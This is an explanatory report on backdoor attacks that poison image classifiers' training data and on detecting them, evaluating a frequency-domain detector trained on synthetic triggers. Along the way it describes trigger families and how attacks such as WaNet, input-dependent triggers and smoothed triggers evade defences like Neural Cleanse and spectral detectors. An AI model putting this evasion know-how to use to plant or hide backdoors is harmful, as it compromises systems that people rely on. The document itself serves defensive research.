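# Training poisoned-data detectors on synthetic triggers: do random blocks and blends stand in for real backdoor attacks?

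## What is a poisoned-data detector, and why train one on simulated triggers?

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally on ordinary inputs but wrongly, in a way the attacker chose, on inputs that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger. Researchers have studied backdoors mostly in image classifiers, where attackers usually create them by poisoning the training data. The attacker adds images that contain the trigger, normally with a false label, and the model learns to associate the trigger with that label.

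A poisoned-data detector is a program that tries to pick out poisoned pictures, either in a training set or among the inputs of a model already in use. Ordinary machine learning would train one on examples of clean and poisoned pictures, but the defender has only clean ones. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) instead altered clean images at random with blocks, noise, shadows and blends, and trained a classifier to tell the altered images from the untouched ones. On average it caught 98.5% of the poisoned images in their tests, although none of the test triggers had appeared in its training. It is less clear whether random edits can stand in for real triggers in general, or only for triggers that resemble them.

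### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They trained a network to sort US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and added to its training data pictures of stop signs with a yellow square near the bottom, about the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed limits. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean data. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. Later benchmarks usually replace the yellow square with a small white one, for instance 3×3 pixels in the lower right corner, and still call the attack BadNets.

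The attack stays hidden because it barely lowers accuracy on clean pictures. People who obtain a model from someone else normally check it on held-out pictures, which contain no trigger. Gu and colleagues considered two such customers, one who pays an outside firm to do the training and one who downloads a finished model and adapts it.

An attacker can succeed with far less access than that. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 poisoned pictures to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Their attacker knew nothing about the model or the rest of the data. Screening the training data is most useful in this case, because the victim trains the model and could remove the poisoned pictures first. They are hard to find, though, because fewer than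 one picture in ten thousand is poisoned.

### Three things a defender can inspect

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, separate detection into three levels ("Trojan" is another word for backdoor).

Dataset-level detection examines a training set for poisoned samples. The defender needs access to the training data, which a customer who outsources training may not have. The method also finds nothing if the attacker edited the model's weights directly instead of poisoning the data.

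Input-level detection checks whether a single input to a model in use will set off a backdoor. STRIP, a well-known method, overlays other images on the suspect one and checks how much the model's predictions change. If the prediction hardly changes whichever image is overlaid, a trigger is probably forcing it.

Model-level detection checks whether a trained model contains a backdoor, without access to any triggered images. Neural Cleanse, an early method, searches for a small patch that would make the model assign every clean image to a single class, and treats an abnormally small patch as a sign of a backdoor.

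Zeng and colleagues' detector works at both the dataset level and the input level because it uses only the image, not the victim model (the model that the attacker has backdoored or hopes to backdoor). This makes the detector easy to deploy, but it also means that detection depends entirely on traces that the trigger leaves in the image.

### Why the defender has no real examples

A spam filter can be trained on spam that people have received, but a backdoor defender has no comparable supply of real attacks, because the attacker can choose any trigger, keeps it secret, and can choose it after reading about the defence.

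Researchers often design new attacks to evade existing defences. Nguyen and Tran (2020) observed that these defences looked for one pattern shared by all poisoned images, so their *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* uses a different pattern for each image. Nguyen and Tran (2021) then introduced *WaNet*, an attack whose trigger slightly warps the image. Neural Cleanse easily detected their first warping models, because the networks had learned stray pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. After they changed the training so that the network responded only to the intended warp, Neural Cleanse no longer detected the attack. A defender who had collected every trigger known a year earlier would have had no warped images to train a detector on.

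Detection also faces a theoretical obstacle. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data unless one assumes something about the attack. Every detector therefore relies on some assumption about what attackers do. For example, if every photograph of one dog breed in a collection happens to show a red collar, a classifier may learn the collar, and the data alone can't show that the collar is an accident and the yellow square is sabotage.

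A defender who doesn't know the attack can train a detector in two ways. The first, called one-class training, is to learn only what clean data look like and flag whatever departs from it. This assumes that poisoned samples are unusual and that most harmless samples are not. The second is to invent triggers that stand in for the real ones and train an ordinary two-class detector. This assumes that real triggers leave traces like those of the invented ones.

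Xu and colleagues tried both approaches for judging whole models. One-class training sometimes worked well, but in other cases they could not train the detector properly without bad examples to contrast with the good. They therefore trained on a broad range of made-up attacks, a method they call jumbo learning. Zeng and colleagues did the equivalent for images, choosing random edits that follow the same general methods as the attacks. Bad examples can teach a detector which oddities indicate an attack, but the detector may learn little beyond the oddities of those examples.

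The difficulty remains. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) presents a training-set detector meant to catch both seen and unseen combinations of trigger and object. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) also addresses detection across diverse triggers.

### The triggers to be caught

Triggers made by the same mechanism form a family. Eight families appear repeatedly in detector tests, and each changes the image differently.

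- Patch (BadNets). The attacker replaces a small block of pixels with a fixed pattern and leaves the rest of the image alone.
- Blended image (Blend). Chen and colleagues mixed a second picture faintly into the first. The usual test version is a Hello Kitty drawing spread over the whole image.
- Sinusoidal overlay (SIG). Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a faint wave of lighter and darker stripes across traffic signs. They left the labels correct, so a person checking labels would find nothing wrong.
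- Warping (WaNet). The attack bends the image slightly and smoothly. It moves existing content about and adds none.
- Sample-specific hidden pattern (ISSBA). Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, gave each image its own invisible noise, which encodes a short text.
- Colour quantisation (BPP). Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduced the number of distinct colour levels and scattered the rounding errors among neighbouring pixels so that no bands of flat colour show.
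- Input-dependent trigger (Dynamic). A generator network draws a different pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image does not work on another. When Nguyen and Tran swapped the patterns around, the model still gave the correct label for 88% to 97% of images, depending on the dataset.
- Physical object. The trigger is a thing in the scene, such as sunglasses or a bandana, and nobody edits the file.

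Physical triggers are difficult for any method that relies on traces of editing. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers wearing seven kinds of object as triggers. In one of their three face-recognition networks, attacks using six of the objects had success rates of 98% or more, while clip-on earrings reached only 69%. Four defences developed against digital triggers, including STRIP and Neural Cleanse, failed to perform as expected.

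People often miss the subtler kinds of trigger, so human inspection cannot replace a detector. Wang and colleagues asked people to sort altered traffic signs from originals. Participants misclassified 5% of images in the patch test, 31% in the warping test and 49% in the colour-quantisation test, where they did about as well as random guessing. A machine may still detect a change that people cannot see, because the attack only works if the victim model picks it up.

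The attacker also does not have to repeat a trigger exactly. *Lilith* (2026) reviews input-dependent and sample-specific attacks and concludes that a backdoor can fire without an exact visual copy of the trigger. Even a defender who recovered one poisoned picture would not have a template for the rest. According to NIST, most existing defences were nonetheless designed for fixed patterns.

### How to score a detector

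Most detectors give each image a score and flag those above a threshold. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.5 scores nine images. The four poisoned images get 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and the five clean ones get 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of poisoned samples flagged | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| False alarm rate | Share of clean samples flagged | 1 of 5, or 20% |
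| AUROC | Chance that a random poisoned sample outscores a random clean one | 18 of 20 pairs, or 0.90 |
| Attack success rate after filtering | Share of triggered inputs that get past the filter and produce the attacker's output | 1 of 4, or 25% |

The last row assumes that the trigger works on the victim model every time, so without the filter the attack would succeed on all four. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch every poisoned image but double the false alarm rate to 40%. The AUROC would stay at 0.90 because it summarizes the ranking across all thresholds (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A detection rate is of little use without the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags every image has a detection rate of 100%.

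False alarms matter more than they seem to in published tests. Zeng and colleagues reported detection rate and overall accuracy on test sets that were half clean and half poisoned. Accuracy is therefore the average of the share of poisoned images caught and the share of clean images passed, so we can calculate the false alarm rate from the two reported figures. On German traffic signs with a watermark trigger, the detection rate was 100% and the accuracy was 93.96%, which means the detector passed 87.92% of clean images and falsely flagged about 12%.

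In a training set of 10,000 such signs with 100 poisoned, a detector with those rates would catch all 100 but also flag nearly 1,200 clean pictures, so only about one flagged picture in thirteen would be poisoned. A defender with plenty of data might be willing to discard all the flagged pictures. The false alarms would be a more serious problem in a car that rejected one clean sign in eight while driving.

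The attack success rate after filtering is closer to what the defender cares about, but it depends on the strength of the attack as well as the quality of the detector. A weak attack has a low success rate however well the filter works, so the rate without filtering should be reported alongside it.

### What "adequate" has to specify

Whether random blocks and blends are adequate stand-ins depends on which trigger families the detector must catch and what false alarm rate is tolerable. A randomly pasted block clearly resembles a patch trigger, and a random blend resembles the Blend attack, but neither obviously resembles a warped image or a pair of sunglasses used as a trigger. The tolerable false alarm rate depends on whether the detector cleans a dataset once or monitors a system continuously.

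An attacker who adapts to the detector is much harder to stop than one who picks a published trigger without knowing about the detector. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, urge researchers to test defences against adaptive attackers. Zeng and colleagues began such testing on their own detector, which relies on the abrupt pixel-to-pixel changes that many triggers leave behind. They designed a smooth trigger with few such changes, and it succeeded on 97.25% of inputs to an unprotected model. They reduced this to 19.72% only after further training the detector on samples of the same smooth trigger, which a real defender would not have.

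Their headline average of 98.5% is a good result, but for a narrower set of conditions. The tests covered patches, watermarks, blends, faint added noise and computer-generated facial features, but not warping, colour quantisation or physical objects. All the attacks predated the detector, and the false alarm rates work out at roughly 1% to 12%, depending on the dataset.

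## How does a detector learn from random blocks, noise and blends?

Zeng and colleagues adapted their method from research on deepfakes. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, published a year earlier, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) examined faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), a type of image generator. These networks build a large picture by enlarging a small one several times, which leaves a faint grid. People rarely notice the grid, but it is easy to find once a mathematical transform rewrites the picture as a sum of waves. Zeng and colleagues looked for traces of backdoor triggers in the same way.

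The defender makes an altered copy of each clean image, transforms originals and copies into waves, and trains the classifier on the results.

### Making the training set

Five random edits, or synthetic manipulations, produce the altered copies:

- White block. A white rectangle of random size covers a random part of the image.
- Coloured block. The rectangle has a random colour value as well as a random size and place.
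- Gaussian noise. Every pixel shifts by a random amount drawn from a bell curve.
- Shadow. A shadow of random shape darkens part of the image.
- Blend. The program picks another image from the same dataset, multiplies it by a small number and adds it to the first.

Zeng and colleagues imitated the attackers' general methods but did not copy the test triggers, which had other shapes and values.

They built a separate training set from each of three collections of pictures.

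| Dataset | Pictures | Training images, half altered | Test images, half poisoned | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos of animals and vehicles | 100,000 | 20,000 | Six-layer convolutional network |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 70,576 | 25,260 | Six-layer convolutional network |
| PubFig | Faces of public figures | 22,140 | 2,768 | Linear model |

Altered copies take almost no effort to make, so the size of the training set depends on how many clean pictures are available. Zeng and colleagues assumed that the defender has a full clean dataset resembling the pictures to be screened. That is realistic for a company checking the inputs of its own system, but less so for someone who has just downloaded a suspect dataset and has no similar clean data.

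Other researchers have since used simulated traces to repair models rather than to train detectors. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a defence for a model that many parties train together without pooling their data. The defence compares clean images with images carrying a block of pixels, finds the frequencies at which they differ most, and adds random noise to the high frequencies of clean images. The noisy images then stand in for triggered ones while the shared model trains.

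### From pixels to waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, represents an image as a sum of cosine waves. A low-frequency wave changes slowly across the image, and the highest-frequency wave alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next. Each wave has a coefficient, a number that gives its strength and sign. There are as many coefficients as pixels, and the image can be recovered exactly from them.

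For a single row of eight pixels, x(0) to x(7), the coefficient at frequency k is

X(k) = w(k) · Σ x(n) · cos(π(2n + 1)k / 16), summed over n = 0 to 7,

where w(0) = √(1/8) and w(k) = ½ for every other k. With these weights the transform is orthonormal, which means that the squared coefficients add up to the same total as the squared pixel values. The square of a coefficient is its energy. For a whole picture, the program applies the transform along every column and then along every row, which gives one coefficient for each pair of horizontal and vertical frequencies.

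A row of pixels that brightens steadily might have the values 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. A very small bright patch could raise the fourth pixel by 100, from 30 to 130.

| Frequency k | Original row | Added by the bright pixel | Edited row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 | 35.4 | 134.4 |
| 1 | −64.4 | 9.8 | −54.7 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −46.2 | −46.2 |
| 3 | −6.7 | −27.8 | −34.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
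| 5 | −2.0 | 41.6 | 39.6 |
| 6 | 0.0 | −19.1 | −19.1 |
| 7 | −0.5 | −49.0 | −49.5 |

The highest-frequency coefficient moves from about −0.5 to about −49.5. The top three frequencies hold about 0.03% of the energy in the original row and about 15% in the edited row. A gradual edit has no such effect. For example, brightening all eight pixels by 100 would change only the first coefficient, by 283.

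The size of the patch also affects which frequencies change most. If the third and fourth pixels both go up by 100, the coefficient at frequency 7 changes by only about −7.5, but the one at frequency 5 changes by 51. A detector that measured only the highest frequency would miss some patches, which is a good reason to give the classifier the whole spectrum and train it on rectangles of many sizes.

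Each number in the last column of the table is the sum of the two before it, apart from rounding, because the DCT is linear, meaning that the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms. A trigger therefore adds its own spectrum to that of the image, whatever the image shows.

A patch replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so what it adds to the image is the difference between the patch and the pixels it covers. A white square pasted on a white sky changes those pixels very little, so it leaves almost no trace.

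### Why natural images make the trace stand out

The high frequencies that a trigger adds are easier to notice because ordinary photographs contain relatively few of them. Most neighbouring pixels have similar values, since they usually belong to the same wall, cheek or patch of sky, and low frequencies describe such areas well. Only edges and fine texture need high frequencies.

Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how the energy in photographs varies with frequency. Averaged over many photographs, energy falls with frequency f roughly as 1/f^α, with α close to 2. Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese (2012), in *Dead leaves and the dirty ground*, note that the exponent varies slightly from image to image, and between natural and man-made surroundings. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports an exponent of 2.0 ± 0.1 for sections of a savanna photograph from Botswana. Randono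 (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, found a steeper exponent of about 3 in a collection of varied photographs shrunk to 96×96 pixels.

The exact value of α matters little here, because energy falls steeply with frequency in every case. A picture 32 pixels wide has frequencies up to 31 along each axis. With α = 2, the energy at frequency 31 is on average about a thousandth of the energy at frequency 1.

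Gaussian noise, by contrast, adds the same expected energy at every frequency. If that energy equals 1% of the natural energy at frequency 1, nobody would notice the difference there, but at frequency 31 the noise would be nearly ten times as strong as the photograph. So a change too faint for people to see can be obvious in the spectrum.

Zeng and colleagues tested eight published triggers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 PubFig faces, using the triggers that suited each dataset. They compared the images' average spectra with and without each trigger, and in every case the triggered images had clearly more energy at high frequencies. They found the same in images of German and Chinese traffic signs.

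Their explanations differ by trigger. A small patch has abrupt edges. A watermark has little relation to the pixels around it, so the values jump at its edges. Some "invisible" triggers are themselves high-frequency noise. A smile or other facial feature drawn by a GAN carries the traces that Frank and colleagues had found in GAN pictures generally. These explanations follow from the mathematics or from earlier measurements, but their account of blending is weaker.

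### Does blending two photographs add high frequencies?

Zeng and colleagues suggest that combining two unrelated images makes neighbouring pixels differ more, which would strengthen the high frequencies. The check below, which is this report's own derivation, indicates that mixing alone does not leave such a trace.

Let X and Y be the coefficients of two independent images at the same non-zero frequency, and suppose that both have the expected energy S. Adding a fraction a of the second image to the first gives

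E[(X + aY)²] = E[X²] + 2a·E[XY] + a²·E[Y²] = (1 + a²)·S.

The middle term disappears because the images are independent and, at non-zero frequencies, their coefficients average out to zero. Many attacks blend by a weighted average instead, keeping 1 − a of the original. The same steps then give

E[((1 − a)X + aY)²] = ((1 − a)² + a²)·S.

With a = 0.1, the plain sum multiplies the energy by 1.01 and the weighted average multiplies it by 0.82. The factor is the same at every non-zero frequency, so the average spectrum keeps its shape. The expected squared difference between neighbouring pixels changes by the same factor, so it rises by just 1% in a plain sum of two photographs and falls by 18% in a weighted average.

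The derivation assumes that the collection's average picture is nearly uniform, since otherwise the coefficients would not average out to zero. Randono found this to be a good approximation for varied photographs, whose average was only slightly brighter towards the top. It is less accurate for centred faces or traffic signs, whose average looks like a blurred face or disc. But a blurred picture has mostly low frequencies, so correcting for it would not provide the change at high frequencies that the explanation needs.

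A mathematical model of images also provides some independent support. Zylberberg and colleagues studied artificial pictures made by dropping discs of random size and brightness on top of one another. They calculated that if the disc sizes follow a power law, making the discs partly transparent multiplies the spectrum by a constant and leaves its form unchanged. With other size distributions the form does change, so the result depends on the scene having objects of many sizes, as natural scenes do.

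Yet the detector caught at least 96% of the blended images in each of the three datasets, so it must be picking up some other signal. There are a few possible explanations for what that signal is.

The most likely explanation is that the trigger picture, a Hello Kitty cartoon with crisp outlines, is sharper than a photograph. If the cartoon had 100 times as much energy as a typical photograph at some high frequency, blending it in at a = 0.1 would double the energy there, because 0.1² × 100 = 1. Random patterns should be even more conspicuous. Chen and colleagues blended in a random pattern, and 115 poisoned samples were enough for an attack success rate above 97%. This explanation works for the test trigger but not for the random blends in the training set, which combine two pictures from the same collection.

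Clipping is another possibility. Pixel values have a maximum, so when a sum exceeds it, the program lowers the value to that maximum, which leaves a small corner in a smooth gradient. It is unclear how much this matters. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* warns that an image's spectrum should be extremely sensitive to such non-linear changes in pixel values. But *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes an experiment in which the physicist Daniel Ruderman reduced greyscale photographs to pure black and white, a far harsher change than clipping. A parameter describing how steeply the spectrum falls changed only from 0.19 to 0.20. Clipping also cannot explain the detection of weighted averages, which never exceed the maximum.

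A blend may also leave traces that an average spectrum doesn't show. In *Learning to Perceive Transparency from the Statistics of Natural Scenes*, Levin, Zomet and Weiss used the fact that most photographs have few edges and corners. Two overlaid photographs have roughly twice as many, so a program can try to split a picture into two layers that together have fewer. Their program succeeded on real photographs with very little texture but failed on nearly all the others, because textured photographs have edges and corners almost everywhere. A trained network might do better, and because the DCT is reversible, its coefficients still contain the evidence.

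Finally, collections contain both blurred and sharp pictures. Suppose a blurred picture has 1% of the average energy at some high frequency. Adding a typical picture at a = 0.1 contributes another 1%, which doubles the blurred picture's energy at that frequency. The average over the whole collection would rise by only 1%, but very smooth pictures would become rarer, and a classifier could learn that difference.

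It is therefore unclear what the detector learned from the random blends. It may have learned to flag excess high frequencies from the rectangles and noise, and caught the Hello Kitty trigger for that reason. Retraining without the random blends would help settle this, but Zeng and colleagues did not report such a test.

### Two classifiers

Zeng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, both at 32×32 pixels. The network slides filters, which are small arrays of learned weights, across the grid of an image's DCT coefficients instead of its pixels. It has six layers of 3×3 filters, with 32 filters in each of the first two layers, 64 in each of the next two and 128 in each of the last two. After every pair of layers, it halves the grid's width and height. A final layer turns the remaining 2,048 numbers into two scores, one for clean and one for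 poisoned. The network has 292,002 adjustable weights. The researchers chose it after simpler models missed too many triggers. Training on CIFAR-10 took 150 passes through the data.

For faces at 224×224 pixels, the detector was a linear model. For each class, it multiplies each of the 150,528 coefficients (224 × 224 × 3 colour channels) by a weight and adds up the results. Training took 50 passes over the training data. Although the model is simple, it has about 301,000 weights, slightly more than the network.

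Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of high-frequency coefficients. A larger picture has more of them, so an edit leaves more evidence. When they tested the linear model on PubFig at ten widths from 32 to 224 pixels, it gave satisfactory results above about 160 pixels.

### The first results

The table gives the detection rate, in per cent, for each trigger and dataset. The first number in each cell is for the frequency detector, and the second is for a comparison detector that Zeng and colleagues trained on raw pixels, without the DCT.

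| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets white square | 90.5 / 1.4 | 92.6 / 17.4 | 96.9 / 72.3 |
| Trojan square (small patterned patch) | 99.8 / 12.6 | 99.9 / 16.9 | 100 / 82.0 |
| Trojan watermark | 99.99 / 72.2 | 100 / 31.5 | 100 / 72.4 |
| Nature (ordinary picture as a patch) | 99.6 / 10.2 | 95.0 / 18.2 | 100 / 87.9 |
| Hello Kitty blend | 96.3 / 30.9 | 99.4 / 69.9 | 100 / 91.8 |
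| Faint noise of limited total strength | 99.99 / 56.5 | 100 / 84.7 | not tested |
| Noise in a limited number of pixels | 100 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 16.6 | not tested |
| GAN-drawn facial feature | not tested | not tested | 100 / 68.3 |

The frequency detector's 20 detection rates average 98.5%, and the pixel detector's average 45.7%. The 98.5% figure weights each pairing of trigger and dataset equally, so it is not the share of attacks a defender could expect to stop in practice.

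BadNets was the hardest trigger to detect in all three datasets, even though its white square is the trigger most like the training edits. The square sometimes falls on a pale background, where it changes little, which may partly explain the result. Detection was lowest on CIFAR-10, at 90.5%. At that rate, an attacker who poisons a few hundred images would still have dozens left after filtering.

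On PubFig, five of the six triggers have an overall accuracy between 97.7% and 99.3%, but the GAN trigger has only 93.96%, despite a detection rate of 100%. The detector must therefore have flagged many more clean images in the GAN test than in the others. The same detector should flag the same number of images each time it is run on the same clean faces, so the GAN result probably comes from a different set-up.

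The pixel detector did worse than the detection rates suggest. On PubFig it caught 68% to 92% of poisoned faces, but its accuracy was only 50% to 62%, so it also flagged about two thirds of the clean faces. On CIFAR-10 it missed most of the poisoned images for five of the seven triggers, including every image with noise in a limited number of pixels.

An image's pixels and frequencies hold the same information, and networks can learn such traces from pixels when the test data resemble the training data. Frank and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of four GANs had produced a picture, or whether it was real. On bedroom pictures, its accuracy was 98.95% from pixels and 99.64% from DCT coefficients.

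The larger difference appeared with a fifth of the training data, where accuracy fell by 13 points for the pixel network and by half a point for the DCT network. The DCT makes the relevant pattern easier to learn because edits that look different as pictures all add energy in the same region of the spectrum. A network trained on pixels may learn what the training rectangles look like, which helps little in detecting a watermark.

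This explanation fits the convolutional network better than the linear model. Each DCT coefficient is a weighted sum of pixels, so any rule a linear model can apply to the coefficients, it could also apply to the pixels directly. The DCT alone therefore cannot enable a linear model to solve a problem that it could not solve from the pixels.

A patch can also raise or lower a coefficient depending on where it lands. In the eight-pixel example, brightening the fourth pixel moves the highest coefficient by −49, and brightening the fifth moves it by +49. These shifts tend to cancel across randomly placed patches, so a linear model would have trouble using the raw coefficients and needs their absolute values instead.

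To handle this, Frank and colleagues took logarithms of the coefficients and then rescaled them. A linear model could then separate real from generated faces with 100% accuracy, compared with 75.78% using pixels. Zeng and colleagues don't mention a logarithm when describing the detector. The linear model's results on PubFig probably depended on a similar step, or on some difference in how the two versions were trained. Anyone rebuilding the detector from the description alone could get much weaker results.

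Even with logarithms, a linear detector may learn little beyond the spectrum of the attack it was trained on. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026), such a detector trained on a single frequency-domain attack did barely better than chance on another.

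## How new were the triggers in the first tests?

The frequency detector caught nearly all the triggers in its first tests, and its training set contained none of them. But a held-out attack, meaning one that is absent from the training data, can still closely resemble something that is present. It can be new in three ways:

- New pattern. The attack uses a mechanism that the training edits imitate, but with different content. For example, the training edits blend in photographs and the attacker blends in a cartoon.
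- New setting. The mechanism is the same, but the attacker chooses a size, opacity or position outside the range of the training edits.
- New mechanism. No training edit imitates the attack's family. Warping would be new in this way to a detector trained on blocks and blends.

A new mechanism is normally the hardest test, but the other two aren't always easy. Chen and colleagues found that blending Hello Kitty into the poisoned training images at 2% opacity was enough for an attack success rate of 83%, whereas a random pattern needed 20% opacity. The energy a blend adds grows with the square of its opacity, so Hello Kitty adds a hundredth as much at 2% as at 20%. A detector trained on the stronger blends could easily miss the fainter ones.

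A new pattern alone can defeat a detector. Zeng and colleagues smoothed a trigger with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, and trained their detector further on images with that trigger. It reached 95.67% accuracy on the same trigger but could not detect others smoothed in the same way. When they instead trained it further on a smooth trigger that they had optimised as an attack, it caught an average of 89.37% of images with the filtered triggers, none of which had been in its training data.

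### Pairing the triggers with the training edits

Zeng and colleagues describe the training edits and test triggers in enough detail to list which edit resembles which trigger, though they did not publish such a list.

| Test trigger | Closest training edit | Match | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets white square | White block | Close | Very little |
| Trojan square | Coloured block | Close | Pattern inside the square |
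| Nature (ordinary picture as a patch) | Coloured block | Close | A picture instead of a plain colour |
| Hello Kitty blend | Random blend | Close | A cartoon instead of a picture from the dataset |
| Faint noise of limited total strength | Gaussian noise | Close | Noise optimised for the attack instead of random |
| Trojan watermark | Random blend | Loose | Pattern and opacity, since the attacker adds the watermark at full strength |
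| Noise in a limited number of pixels | Coloured block or Gaussian noise | Loose | Changes a few pixels, not a solid rectangle or the whole image |
| GAN-drawn facial feature | None | None | Mechanism |

Five of the eight triggers have a close counterpart among the training edits and differ from it mostly in pattern. The watermark and the noise in a few pixels are harder to classify. Only the GAN trigger clearly has a new mechanism.

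The BadNets square may not have been new, because the random process that produces white rectangles can also produce white squares. Zeng and colleagues did not give the range of sizes, but suppose that a fifth of the 50,000 altered CIFAR-10 images received a white block whose width and height were chosen independently and uniformly from 1 to 32 pixels. About ten training images would then contain a white square exactly 3 pixels wide.

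They argue that the training edits differ from the test triggers in shape and value, and reproduce only the high-frequency traces of two general methods: pasting a small patch and covering much or all of the image. This is convincing for the Trojan square and Hello Kitty, which look nothing like a plain rectangle or a second photograph, but less so for the white square.

A better argument in their favour is that the pixel detector was trained on exactly the same edits and still missed almost every BadNets square on CIFAR-10. Similarity between the edits and the triggers therefore can't explain the results by itself.

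The test triggers were not in the training set, so the detector cannot have caught them by memorising them. A defender who knows the general methods of attack therefore does not need to know the attacker's pattern, which is useful because many attackers will use a published method. The tests do not show that the detector would catch a method the defender never thought of.

The GAN trigger is the only direct evidence on that point, and it is weak. Zeng and colleagues tested it only on faces. The detector's accuracy there, 93.96%, is unusually low and identical to the figure for two triggers on German traffic signs, so it may be a copying error. They had also borrowed the DCT from research on detecting GAN images, so although the GAN trigger was new to the detector, they had good reason to expect the method to work on it.

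### Eight architectures compared

Zeng and colleagues also published results for the simpler detectors they tried on CIFAR-10 before settling on six layers. They trained all eight on the same random edits. The table gives percentages, and the last column is the lowest detection rate among the Trojan watermark, the Trojan square, Nature and the faint noise of limited total strength. The comparison omits the Hello Kitty blend.

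| Detector | Weights | Training accuracy | BadNets caught | Noise in a few pixels caught | Lowest of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6,146 | 83.35 | 28.41 | 50.00 | 99.56 |
| One hidden layer | 393,602 | 88.23 | 21.89 | 23.50 | 99.16 |
| 3 convolutional layers, up to 32 filters | 10,214 | 95.55 | 72.85 | 47.03 | 99.47 |
| 3 layers, up to 64 filters | 31,862 | 97.15 | 71.72 | 14.61 | 99.60 |
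| 3 layers, up to 128 filters | 109,718 | 98.36 | 75.44 | 97.80 | 99.67 |
| 4 layers, up to 128 filters | 245,014 | 98.44 | 78.18 | 93.43 | 99.65 |
| 5 layers, up to 128 filters | 278,870 | 98.58 | 77.33 | 82.56 | 99.57 |
| 6 layers, up to 128 filters | 292,002 | 98.64 | 90.50 | 100 | 99.61 |

Four of the triggers are so easy to detect that the architecture hardly matters. Even the linear model caught more than 99% of images with these triggers, although it also flagged about a fifth of clean images.

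The other two triggers are very different. The three-layer network with up to 64 filters classified 97.15% of its training images correctly but detected only 14.61% of the images with noise in a few pixels. A smaller network with lower training accuracy detected 47.03%. The five-layer network had slightly higher training accuracy than the largest three-layer network (98.58% vs. 98.36%) but detected fewer of the images with this trigger (82.56% vs. 97.80%).

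Adding the sixth layer raised training accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points, or about 60 more of the 100,000 training images classified correctly. But it raised the detection rate for BadNets from 77.33% to 90.50%, or about 1,300 more of the 10,000 poisoned test images. No one could have predicted such a difference from the training accuracies alone.

### Why success on random edits predicts so little

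Training accuracy is an average over many kinds of edit, whereas an attacker uses only one kind of trigger. In a training set that is half clean and half altered,

accuracy = ½(1 − F) + ½ Σ pᵢdᵢ,

where F is the false alarm rate on the clean images, pᵢ is the share of altered images with edit i, and dᵢ is the share of those that the detector catches. If very small white rectangles make up 2% of the altered images, a detector can miss every one of them and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. In the BadNets test, however, every poisoned image has a small white square.

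The formula also gives an upper limit on the share of altered training images each network missed. The five-layer network made errors on 1.42% of its training images. Even if every error was on an altered image, it missed only 2.84% of the altered ones, but it missed 22.67% of the images with BadNets squares. The three-layer network with up to 64 filters missed at most 5.7% of the altered training images but 85.39% of the images with noise in a few pixels.

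Networks can also separate the same training images by different rules. One might add up the energy at high frequencies, and another might respond to the combination of frequencies that a long straight edge produces. Both would work well on large rectangles, but the second could fail on a few changed pixels, which contain no long edge. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes how models that do equally well on data like their training data can behave differently on other data. Zeng and colleagues did not examine which rules their networks had learned, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

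Malware detection offers a clearer example of a detector learning the wrong rule. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps. When the researchers used malicious apps from Google's store instead, it caught only 84.6%, although overall accuracy barely changed, from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address of Google's store, so the classifier had partly learned where apps came from. Random edits could mislead a backdoor detector in the same way if they share a feature that real triggers lack.

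### Choosing the detector by its test results

Zeng and colleagues looked for the simplest network that scored above 90% against every attack they evaluated. Only the six-layer network qualified, and its score on BadNets was barely high enough at 90.50%. So they used the test attacks to choose the detector and then reported its performance on the same attacks.

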